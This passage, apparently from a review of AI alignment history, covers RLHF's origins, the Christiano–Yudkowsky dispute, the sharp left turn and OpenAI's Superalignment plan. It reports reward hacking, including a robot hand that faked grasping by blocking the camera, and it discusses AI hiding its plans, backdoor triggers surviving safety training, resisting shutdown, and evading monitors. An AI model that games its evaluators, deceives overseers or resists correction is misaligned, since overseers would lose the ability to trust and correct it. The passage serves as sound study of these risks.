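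Christiano agreed that this was a real problem. He hoped that a smarter overseer with access to the weaker system's internal workings could spot the hidden signal. He accepted that this was a hard research problem but saw no reason yet for extreme pessimism. He had also argued in 2016 that MIRI's doubts about prosaic alignment were nowhere near rigorous, because showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution. That is a fair criticism of MIRI's confidence, but it does not show that any particular method will work.

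### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well, but most people can tell when it has done so. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's ability to recognise good behaviour to train software agents whose tasks had no visible score. The method has four steps, which run at the same time:

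1. The agent acts in a simulated world, and software cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment in a clip.
4. The agent trains to earn as much predicted reward as possible, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

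If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

When the totals are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent if the first clip's total is one point higher, and to about 88 per cent if it is two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Chess ratings similarly turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. The researchers also assumed that people answered at random 10 per cent of the time, because a tired or careless person can get even an easy comparison wrong.

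Most of the people giving feedback were contractors who knew nothing about the method and had read only a sentence or two about each task. The researchers withheld the real scores from the agents. They also hid the signals that a game had ended, because an agent could have used those signals as evidence that it had done badly.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Usually close to training on the real score |
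| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning in most games, with mixed final scores |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned to move forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Kept level much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

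People needed no more than about five hours for any task and judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. In a few cases their feedback worked better than the standard method. In Enduro, an ordinary agent rarely passes another car by chance, so it has little to learn from, but people rewarded the agent they were training for getting closer. In Qbert, the agent trained on feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

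The evidence is strongest for the robotics tasks and games, where the researchers could compare their results with the real score. But because these tasks already had a score, they did not need the method. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), explains that such games are useful because a known score allows objective evaluation and lets software simulate human preferences, which speeds up experiments. In the 2017 study, the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the backflips and the other new behaviours, so those results are weaker evidence that people outside the team could have taught them.

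The study also produced reward hacking with a learned reward. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so volleys went on endlessly. Fresh comparisons throughout training helped prevent this. *Compendium of Problems with RLHF*, a later list of criticisms of the method (usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), points to a more worrying case from the same project. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object. More feedback from the same viewpoint would not have corrected this, because the evaluators could not see the fault.

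### From an alignment experiment to ChatGPT

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explained that he had meant the experiment as a first step, to show that the basic method worked before studying where it failed. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in the method's deeper difficulties.

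Christiano also wanted to apply the method to language models. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then with similar plans, and in 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led its deployment.

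Human feedback is commercially attractive because it can train a language model to give the kind of answers people prefer. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. ChatGPT soon became very popular.

People who worry about superintelligence still disagree about whether this was a success. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and guessed that its effect equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano thought human feedback mattered less than ChatGPT's new format, a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use. He believed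 a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Habryka's sharpest criticism was that supporters of the research were inconsistent. As he recalled, they had said other people would do it anyway when discussing its harms, but that it might not happen without them when discussing its benefits. Christiano answered that someone was certain to do it sooner or later. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, he added that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and would have found this method or something equally good. If so, the early work did less harm than Habryka thought, but also less good, since it only made the method available a little sooner.

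Some critics also argued that feedback hides problems by training models to avoid behaviour that looks bad. Christiano granted that some bad behaviour looks fine, but replied that researchers could still study models trained without feedback or with deliberately weak supervisors, and that developers would otherwise use cruder fixes. His stronger argument was that many later proposals, including debate between AI systems, need a way to learn from expensive human judgements, and the 2017 experiment showed that this could be affordable.

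By 2025 and 2026, human feedback was one of several standard training methods, and companies also trained models on other models' judgements and on tasks that software can mark. Safety researchers mostly see human feedback as useful for faults that people can recognise. Hubinger thought in 2025 that alignment would be comparatively easy if those were the only faults. Bowkis and colleagues warned in 2026 that training for human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, a problem already seen on a small scale with the robot hand.

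### Employers, publication and computing power

*Concrete Problems* had authors at both companies and universities. Amodei, Olah and Mané were at Google Brain, a research group inside Google, and Steinhardt was at Stanford. Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and did some of his work as a contractor, partly at OpenAI. By June 2017 he and Amodei were both at OpenAI, where Amodei managed him. They ran the feedback experiment with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, which Google owned.

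OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no chatbot to sell, so the hypothesis that companies favour the safety problems of their own products does not explain why this research began. It may help explain why the method later received so much more engineering effort than, say, safe exploration.

Universities began setting up safety centres in the same period. Oxford already had Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2016 Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. That year Russell and three Berkeley colleagues described a game in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing in advance what that reward is. The robot learns from what the person does, and its uncertainty can give it a reason to let the person switch it off. Christiano and colleagues described their experiment as a special case of this game, in which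 the person can only express preferences between clips.

MIRI doubted that uncertainty would be enough, because a system could be uncertain about some things and still be confident about the point on which it is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that is supposed to follow people's preferences. The AI decides to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

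Publication norms made experiments more attractive. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that others could run, and hoped for a shared set of safety tests like the existing language benchmarks. MIRI's attempts at clearer thinking were hard to publish. Christiano first considered using simulated preferences, until Amodei persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. He later observed that most audiences are unmoved by research on a speculative flaw in a method nobody has built yet. Roytburg and Miller note the opposite danger of what critics call "safetywashing", in which researchers treat good benchmark scores as a substitute for the values the scores are supposed to represent.

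Research on human feedback needed little computing power at first. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in rented computing. The 5,000 or so human comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. A university laboratory could have afforded that. Language models required more resources, and Irving's team had to build substantial infrastructure to train and run them while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. After that, a researcher who wanted to study human feedback on the most capable models had good reason to join a company.

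Some researchers left OpenAI despite this access. Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic, another AI company. Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021), left at the start of 2021 to return to theory. By the end of that year he was at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

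## The dispute over whether lessons carry over to superintelligence, 2022 to 2025

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a long numbered list of reasons to expect alignment to fail. Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of Yudkowsky's list.

Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems might deliberately and permanently take control from people, that the world might go from feeling AI's first large effects to being unrecognisable within years or even months, and that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties. He disagreed mainly about how much people could learn from weaker systems before a superintelligence arrived, a question on which the safety plans of the leading AI companies depend.

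Yudkowsky would have counted a powerful system as a success if it had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible in principle, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that had turned out to work. He compared those methods to a simple improvement in neural networks. For decades most networks used a fragile function called the sigmoid, which made networks with many layers hard to train. The function max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, turned out to work much better. Yudkowsky expected people to build the first superintelligence with fragile alignment methods, the equivalent of sigmoids.

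### One chance to succeed

Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from the consequences of the first serious mistake. Once an AI system is capable enough to kill everyone, an alignment failure may do so, leaving nobody to try again. Scientists usually solve difficult problems through many failed attempts, and he thought a century of unlimited retries would solve this one too. But he also saw a deadline, because hardware is widespread and methods keep improving. He guessed that two years after one developer could destroy the world, five more would be able to.

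Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He accused Yudkowsky of moving from that claim to a much stronger one, that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano argued that researchers could already make progress on small-scale examples of alignment failures, standards for understanding neural networks that they could not yet meet, and unanswered theoretical questions. He worried that nothing would force them to. A company can build a valuable product without solving alignment, so it may carry on without a solution until it is too late. He concluded that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder, but the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

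The accusation is partly unfair, because Yudkowsky granted that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. The disagreement is about whether that information will still apply to superintelligence.

Engineers sometimes succeed on the first try. They cannot repair most satellites after launch, so they test the parts in vacuum chambers and expose them to radiation beforehand. Some satellites fail anyway, but many work. These tests are informative partly because a satellite cannot recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a capable AI system might do.

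There may also be no single critical try. If many AI systems gradually take over more of the economy and government, developers might repair each flawed release before the next, as they have done with chatbots. That would make the problem easier, but people could still lose control without any one release looking decisive, if they gradually came to depend on AI systems so heavily that they could no longer switch them off.

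### Gradual progress and sudden danger

Shah and colleagues accept part of Yudkowsky's argument. They think a major problem would very likely take everyone by surprise if developers went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. But they assume that progress will be approximately continuous, without such a step, so Google DeepMind can keep testing its methods as models improve and discover which of its beliefs no longer hold at higher levels of ability.

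Even so, Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and set off a runaway feedback loop. Developers would then have many intermediate systems to study but little time to study them, so Google DeepMind might give AI systems more of the safety work. Shah and colleagues also find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that developers can quickly add to existing training over methods with stronger theoretical guarantees that may not be ready in time.

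The most capable systems this approach covers match or exceed the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A researcher who favours working on superintelligence directly could accept the whole approach and still object that it postpones the hardest part. OpenAI's iterative deployment has a similar weakness. Users can find faults that a company's testers never imagined, but OpenAI can learn only from those that appear while it can still correct them.

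Steady growth in ability can also make an AI system suddenly more dangerous, since a system that improves a little every month may go from having no realistic way to escape human control to having one. Yudkowsky expected that many of the assumptions behind earlier safety methods would then fail at about the same time. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's prediction of sharp gains was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He expected AI systems to get gradually better at improving themselves through ordinary research and development, with no special threshold at which a system becomes smart enough to start.

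Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the direct side some support, although it mainly argues for experiments. Several of Anthropic's founders had helped show in 2019 that AI models improve predictably as they grow. Yet Anthropic thought that large models differ in kind from small ones, and that some changes are sudden and unpredictable. It concluded that safety researchers need access to the largest models, because many serious problems might appear only when models are near human level.

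A direct researcher can extend that reasoning and argue that if experiments on small models miss the problems of large ones, experiments on large models may miss the problems of a superintelligence. Anthropic acknowledged this risk, writing that even if researchers dealt with every fault in existing systems, they should not assume that the same methods would work on later systems. But it argued that theory has a poor record too. AI researchers long believed on theoretical grounds that neural networks might get stuck during training, but this turned out not to be a serious obstacle, and other important behaviour of neural networks surprised them.

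### Judging work that people cannot do

Anthropic argued that people may be unable to supervise a system much more competent than they are, just as a chess novice cannot reliably spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. Yudkowsky gave the example of someone in the thirteenth century who examines a correct design for an air conditioner and still does not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physical laws that nobody then knew. Similarly, people might read a superintelligence's plan in full and still be unable to foresee its effects.

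Christiano replied that in almost every field of research and development, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A company can test a new battery, for example, without being able to invent one. If the same is true of alignment research, people could use ideas from AI systems that are better researchers than they are.

This reply works better for some subjects than others. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the wider debate, points out that software can check a formal mathematical proof with perfect confidence. Nothing comparable exists for military strategy, running a business or making a powerful AI system safe. People still make progress in such fields by judging whether ideas are plausible and fit together, but they are much easier to fool when they rely on that judgement. Christiano's rule also comes mostly from cases in which the author of an answer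 wants it to work. A contract written by a cleverer opponent is harder to check than one of the same length written by a colleague.

Companies hope to close this gap by having AI systems help with the checking. Shah and colleagues do not plan to rely on people alone to supervise sufficiently powerful systems, and Anthropic wanted to turn a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of AI supervision. Anthropic also proposed rewarding a system for steps that experts understand, rather than for results. A system trained this way would have no incentive to use methods it could not justify to people. In 2023 Anthropic thought this might be the most promising way to train safe systems up to human level and somewhat beyond. That range excludes systems far above human level, whose best methods may have no steps that people can follow.

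### Good behaviour from a weak system

Bensinger and colleagues argue that if you gave someone power in a board game while they knew you were watching, you would learn nothing about whether they would abuse great power. A superintelligence with no real chance to take control might similarly behave well because misbehaving would gain it nothing.

Yudkowsky estimated how many alignment problems would appear too late by considering when AI systems might become deceptive. One such problem is that a system may deliberately look more aligned than it is. If nobody knows when this problem will appear relative to the others, a reasonable guess is that it will come about halfway through. Around half of the alignment problems would then appear only after systems had begun to deceive the people looking for them.

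Christiano thought this argument was misleading or wrong, because researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems make no difference, because deception alone is enough to cause disaster. If they solve it, they can study the later problems in systems that no longer hide them. So the number of later problems does not much affect the overall chance of success. This is a good reply to the "half", provided researchers can tell when they have solved deception and still have time for the remaining problems.

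Researchers can create weak examples of dangerous traits in current models. Anthropic planned to deliberately train such traits into small models and measure how they change with scale, so that it could predict when they might appear in larger models. It ruled out doing this with models capable of serious harm. Yudkowsky had anticipated such experiments. He thought they would help only if researchers foresaw every problem that would matter, produced each one early, and found solutions that still worked in far more capable systems.

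The results so far are mixed. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, recount an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. The researchers deliberately made models that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. Standard safety training, including training on examples designed to provoke bad behaviour, could fail to remove the fault. The experiment showed that people can study this kind of hidden fault before it becomes dangerous, but also that standard training may not remove it even when researchers know it is there.

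Anthropic thought looking inside the model could also help deal with deception. If its training methods succeeded, it expected to have models that passed even very hard tests. Such results could mean that alignment was easy or that the models were only pretending to be aligned. Anthropic thought telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible with other methods, but "merely very difficult" by studying a model's internal workings.

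Much also depends on whether AI systems start to plot against people before or after they become able to win. If they start much earlier, their attempts will be clumsy, and researchers can catch them and test remedies. If they start much later, people will have very capable systems that are not plotting and can help with the problem. The worst case is that systems start plotting at nearly the same time as they become able to win, or that they learn to hide their plans long before they can carry them out. Christiano doubted that they could also hide their abilities for long, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things. Such training makes a sudden display of unsuspected ability less likely, but it does not show what a system would do with that ability.

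### Whether ability spreads further than alignment

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares imagined a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and other simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let their operators remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes able to master subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. It keeps the habits of accurate thinking it learned in the games, but starts to resist being switched off. Soares called this a "sharp left turn".

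He expected this because a system with a false belief makes bad predictions, and training changes it until it predicts better. The same principles of good reasoning help with almost any task, so different kinds of training all push a system towards them. Nothing pushes a system towards human goals in the same way. Two systems with different goals can both pass every test during training and reason equally well afterwards. A more capable system may also realise that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal, and override the training that taught it to accept shutdown.

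Soares and Yudkowsky both supported the argument with MIRI's older example of natural selection and contraception. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because developers deliberately shape an AI system's training. He thought that if breeders had selected people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, these traits would probably hold across the present range of human behaviour. He thought they might break down only far beyond current human abilities, especially if the smartest people who were still friendly ran the breeding programme.

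He also denied that training requires a drastic leap from low to high intelligence, since developers can continue alignment training as a system's ability rises. This objection to the OpenMind story is strong if ability grows over many rounds of training, but weaker if an AI system can go on learning and inventing after its developers have stopped checking each step.

That possibility is the main subject of Byrnes's review. People make scientific progress by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. An AI system that could do all three would create new situations for itself, just as people created a world of ice cream and video games that their inherited tastes had not prepared them for. Byrnes expected the change to be more gradual than a single training run, giving developers perhaps two years, but he feared they would waste that time.

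Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope had argued the opposite, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. As Byrnes explains their view, people usually find it easier to know what they want than to achieve it. Someone who has no idea how to make a plague can still firmly oppose making one. An AI system could therefore learn human preferences about things that neither it nor anyone else can yet do.

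Millidge and Pope make a good case that an AI system could understand what people want. Soares worries about what the system will pursue, and understanding what people want does not determine that. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. If people review each new idea, they can explain their preferences as new choices arise, but an AI system that runs a company alone for years will face choices that nobody discussed with it. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic because he doubts that people will stay closely involved.

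Dung and Mai report that Betley and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code, and that the models then unexpectedly behaved badly on many unrelated subjects. A later study traced this to features inside the models that correlate with "evil" characters, which the models had picked up from their original training text. These results make it harder to assume that a model will generalise from its training as its developers intended, but they do not confirm the sharp left turn, because the experiments did not involve a leap in ability.

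Soares admitted that his view was awkward to test. He expected models to do better on measures of alignment before a sharp left turn, so he did not count such progress as evidence against him. A proper technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not say in advance which levels. He may still be right, but incremental researchers cannot easily persuade him with good results, and he has few ways to persuade them before a disaster.

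### A calculation about hidden flaws

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why intelligent people can draw such different conclusions from the same successful tests.

Suppose that a new system has a serious flaw with probability 0.8. A share s of such flaws cannot appear before correction becomes impossible. Developers run n rounds of tests and repairs, and each round removes half of the remaining risk from the flaws that can appear. The probability that a serious flaw survives is then

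0.8 × [s + (1 − s)/2^n].

| Share of flaws that stay hidden (s) | Risk after 0 rounds | Risk after 5 rounds | Risk after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.0008 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

If every flaw can appear in time, five rounds of testing reduce the risk to 2.5 per cent, and five more almost eliminate it. If 30 per cent of flaws stay hidden, five rounds leave a risk of about 26 per cent, and further testing cannot bring it below 24 per cent. The developers would see the same pattern in both cases, finding and fixing fewer flaws in each round than in the last.

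The dispute is largely about the size of s. Incremental researchers who expect continuous progress and early warnings think s is small. Yudkowsky's guess about deception suggests that s is closer to one half, although he was counting kinds of problems, not their share of the risk.

The calculation also shows why the best strategy may change over time. With s at 0.3, the first round of testing reduces the risk from 80 to 52 per cent, but a sixth round reduces it by less than one percentage point. Research that halved s at that stage would instead reduce the risk from about 26 to 14 per cent. Such research might find ways to produce hidden flaws early or develop a theory of which flaws to expect.

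In practice, a remedy for a visible flaw may also fix a hidden one, which has the same effect as making s smaller. Much of the case for incremental research depends on this kind of transfer. But a repair can also hide a flaw. Yudkowsky warned that if developers train a model against a detector of bad thoughts, they will get some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that the detector misses. In that case s would rise with every round.

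Nobody has measured s, and counting known flaws cannot measure it because the count omits hidden ones. Researchers can get some evidence by checking whether the serious flaws in each new generation of models could have been found in the previous one if someone had looked hard enough. If many could not, s is probably large. In 2026, experimenters tested more directly whether safety training carries over to new situations, but they too could test only systems that people still controlled.

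### Help from systems near human level

Christiano had another reason to think that present limits on human researchers might not decide the outcome. He expected AI systems to become useful for alignment research well before they became catastrophically dangerous. They would suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes, at first in small ways. He thought that by the time AI systems could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. In 2023, OpenAI formed a research team based on this hope to build an automated alignment researcher.

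Yudkowsky thought that an AI system weak enough to be safe would also be too weak to stop another developer from building a dangerous one. He therefore looked for a single decisive action that an aligned system could take to prevent this, and believed that any such action required a dangerous level of intelligence. Christiano rejected this search because he thought aligned systems could reduce the risk in many smaller ways, such as improving alignment methods and producing convincing evidence of danger.

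The idea remained central to the debate in 2025. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticises one of the main arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He proposes controlling both the motivations of AI systems and the options open to them well enough to use their labour. Bensinger and colleagues reject any plan to use unaligned systems to help align a superintelligence.

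AI systems doing research could easily increase the number of test rounds in the calculation. They would be far more valuable if they could reduce s by finding flaws that people would never have thought to look for. They might miss these flaws too if they had the same blind spots as the people who trained them. They would also speed up the development of more capable AI, as Christiano acknowledged, so people would gain time only if alignment research sped up more than that development did.

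### Adding more layers of protection

If no single method is reliable, developers can use several and hope they do not all fail together. Engineers call this defence in depth, and nuclear power stations rely on it. OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its 2025 approach, and Google DeepMind uses it to guard against misuse of its models.

Dung and Mai show that the risk of several safety methods all failing together depends on how correlated their failures are. If ten methods each have a 10 per cent chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail under the same conditions, the chance is still 10 per cent, and nine of the methods add no protection.

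Even a modest overlap in how the methods fail removes most of the benefit of combining them. To extend their example, if half of each method's 10 per cent chance of failure comes from a single event that defeats all ten, the chance that everything fails is about 5 per cent, however many similar methods the developers add. Hidden flaws limit the value of extra tests in the same way.

Dung and Mai looked for such weaknesses by checking seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. They reasoned from the published literature and ran no experiments. The methods that companies can most easily adopt had nearly the same weaknesses. These are human feedback, feedback from other AI systems, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model performs better than the weaker supervisor whose labels trained it. All three could fail if AI ability increased suddenly,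 if deception appeared early in training, or if checking work was little easier than doing it.

The most promising combination they found was representation engineering and debate between AI systems. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

| Condition | Debate | Representation engineering |
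|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept extra cost or weaker performance | Unclear | Should still work |
| Ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | May fail | Should still work |
| Deception appears early in training | Should still work | May fail |
| AI systems collude | May fail | Should still work |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | May fail | Should still work |
| Checking is little easier than doing | May fail | Should still work |
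| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | May fail | May fail |

The two methods cover almost all of each other's weaknesses, except for the possibility that good behaviour in training will generalise dangerously. Of the seven methods, only Scientist AI seemed free of that weakness. It is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. The defence-in-depth argument therefore runs into the same problem that Soares and Christiano were arguing about, and adding more layers does not avoid it.

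Dung and Mai ask a useful question, but they acknowledge that their answers are tentative. Their yes-or-no table cannot show how likely each condition is or how strongly any two failures are correlated. Some entries are also debatable. They expect representation engineering to work on systems of any ability, although nobody has tried it on a superintelligence. For iterated amplification, Christiano's method of repeatedly building a better overseer from copies of a weaker system, they list no weakness to deception or collusion in the table but warn of both in the text. They also left out monitoring and safety tests, which might fail under different conditions from training methods and so add more protection.

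### An argument that alignment has no final solution

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) interprets MIRI's position as assuming that people could solve alignment once and then safely resume AI development. Großmann rejects this assumption and argues that alignment has no clear target, that nobody can guarantee it even for a clear target, and that aligned systems could still cause great harm.

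The first claim starts from the fact that human values differ between people and change over time. AI systems may also change the values by which people later judge them. The right action can depend on facts that nobody knows yet. For example, an AI system might help a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, and a new disease might later turn out to use nearly the same mechanism. These are serious problems for anyone who wants AI to follow human values in general, but they matter less for Yudkowsky's much narrower aim of having some people survive.

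Großmann's argument that alignment is unsolvable relies partly on the theory of computation. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given interesting property on all possible inputs. Even for simple kinds of neural network, no known method answers all such questions efficiently. Monitoring a system during use also has theoretical limits, and it works less reliably when AI agents know that someone is watching.

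These results concern the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers constantly write programs that they can prove will stop, by choosing designs that are easy to reason about. AI developers might be able to do something similar. Soares did not ask for proof, and called attempts to get provable guarantees for such systems "silly". Resolution does call for mathematical guarantees, but only that unsafe behaviour is sufficiently unlikely under stated assumptions. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that a universal safety test is possible, but do not show that people cannot align a particular superintelligence well enough.

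The claim that alignment is insufficient is more persuasive. Großmann argues that AI systems can each do what their developers intend and still produce bad results together, through competition or their effects on institutions. Shen and colleagues (2026) found that organisations made up of several AI agents can become better at achieving their goals and less aligned at the same time. Researchers who test one model at a time could miss such effects, whether they work on current systems or on superintelligence. But this is a reason to do other work alongside alignment research, since a world with many superintelligent systems would hardly be safer if each were also misaligned.

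### What the arguments implied about where to work

In 2023, Anthropic held that nobody knew how hard alignment would be. It described an optimistic scenario in which existing methods are largely enough, an intermediate one that requires a major scientific effort, and a pessimistic one in which nobody can control a system much smarter than people. The pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so Anthropic thought it should act as if it might be in the pessimistic scenario unless it had enough evidence otherwise. If its methods failed, it would provide evidence of this and call for a halt.

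Anthropic used this uncertainty, together with the need for large models, to justify being an AI company. Outsiders could send questions to a company's model, but Anthropic believed it had to develop models itself to work on their training and internal workings. It recognised that this approach to safety research could speed up the development of dangerous technology. It generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. After training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research first, then began to deploy it once the gap with publicly available models had narrowed.

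In notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak objected that it never discusses incentives. Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, and Matuschak asked why they would resist. This is a serious omission, because the plan requires a company to recognise evidence against its own business and act on it. The evidence is also likely to be ambiguous, since Anthropic itself expected that signs of the pessimistic scenario might appear suddenly and be hard to spot.

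Yudkowsky made a related complaint that almost all safety researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. Christiano was much more hopeful about experiments, but he also saw researchers drifting towards whatever was easiest to make progress on, without worrying too much about whether it helped. Neither measured this, but their agreement gives some support to the hypothesis that career rewards influence which problems researchers choose.

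Dung and Mai connect these incentives to particular methods through a "safety tax", the cost or loss of performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer. Human feedback has almost no safety tax because it also makes products better. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so they expect private companies to avoid it for fear of falling behind. They suggest that well-funded public projects could develop it instead, but they think research on combining debate with existing training suits the leading companies, which already have the necessary infrastructure.

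## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team four years to work out how to align a superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Leike had worked on the 2017 backflip experiment while at DeepMind and had headed OpenAI's alignment research since 2021. Sutskever and Leike wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction, and that OpenAI had no solution for controlling it. They expected human feedback to stop working once people could no longer judge what a system did.

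### An AI system that does the research

OpenAI aimed directly at aligning superintelligence, rather than AI of roughly human ability, because it was unsure how fast the technology would improve and wanted to prepare for the harder case. Sutskever and Leike did not expect people to reach this goal alone, so they planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research at about the level of a human expert, and have it do most of the work. Leike had argued for this in 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He wanted to build a system good enough to help people find better methods, rather than solve alignment once and for all.

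The plan ran roughly as follows:

1. Start with a model capable enough to do alignment research. Leike thought somebody would build one whether or not OpenAI did.
2. Train it to do that research honestly, using AI assistants to help people judge its work and finding ways to make its good behaviour carry over to work they cannot judge.
3. Check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside the model.
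4. Test those checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch the worst of them.
5. Run many copies of the researcher and have them work out how to align a more capable successor.
6. Repeat with each successor until the methods are good enough for a superintelligence.

Leike told Daniel Filan in a July 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he wanted AI systems to take over 99 or even 99.9 per cent of research tasks. If people had to do only one task in a hundred, the same staff could produce up to a hundred times as much research. He also thought AI might begin to improve itself very quickly, and saw no way for human researchers to keep up if it did.

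Leike hoped to know by mid-2025 which methods would work and to have the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving a year to align superintelligence itself. The schedule also depended on other people making models more capable. His team had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research, but it wasn't capable enough to help much. If models stayed that weak, he said, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

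The team's daily work was incremental, because it could test most of its methods on existing models. Researchers could plant flaws, for example, and measure how much an AI assistant helped people find them. Leike told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that in an earlier OpenAI experiment, people found 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they could read criticism written by a model. Researchers can also train a copy of the model to recognise flawed answers, then ask the ordinary model to describe what is wrong with those answers. If the trained copy recognises many flaws that the ordinary model never mentions, people who rely on the ordinary model's criticism are missing problems that it could have described.

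OpenAI had also used GPT-4 to write explanations of about 300,000 neurons (the small computing units inside a network) in the older model GPT-2. One neuron, for example, responded to mentions of Canada. Most of the explanations were poor, but no human team would have attempted to explain so many neurons. Leike wanted to use such tools only for checking models and, like Yudkowsky, warned against training a model to pass the checks. To test these checks, he proposed giving a model a harmless secret aim, such as getting somebody to say a catchphrase, and seeing whether anyone noticed.

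### Filan's objection

Filan pointed out that a useful alignment researcher would need to be creative, plan towards a goal, and understand in detail how AI systems go wrong. A system with all those abilities might already be dangerous. Filan asked what problems would be left for such a system to solve if OpenAI could make it trustworthy.

Leike answered that the hardest problems would be left. He had no idea how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and thought perhaps nobody alive could work it out. Aligning the next model, a little more capable than the current one, seemed substantially easier because people could read and understand much of what it did. If people managed to align it, a system as capable as they were should be able to align the model after that.

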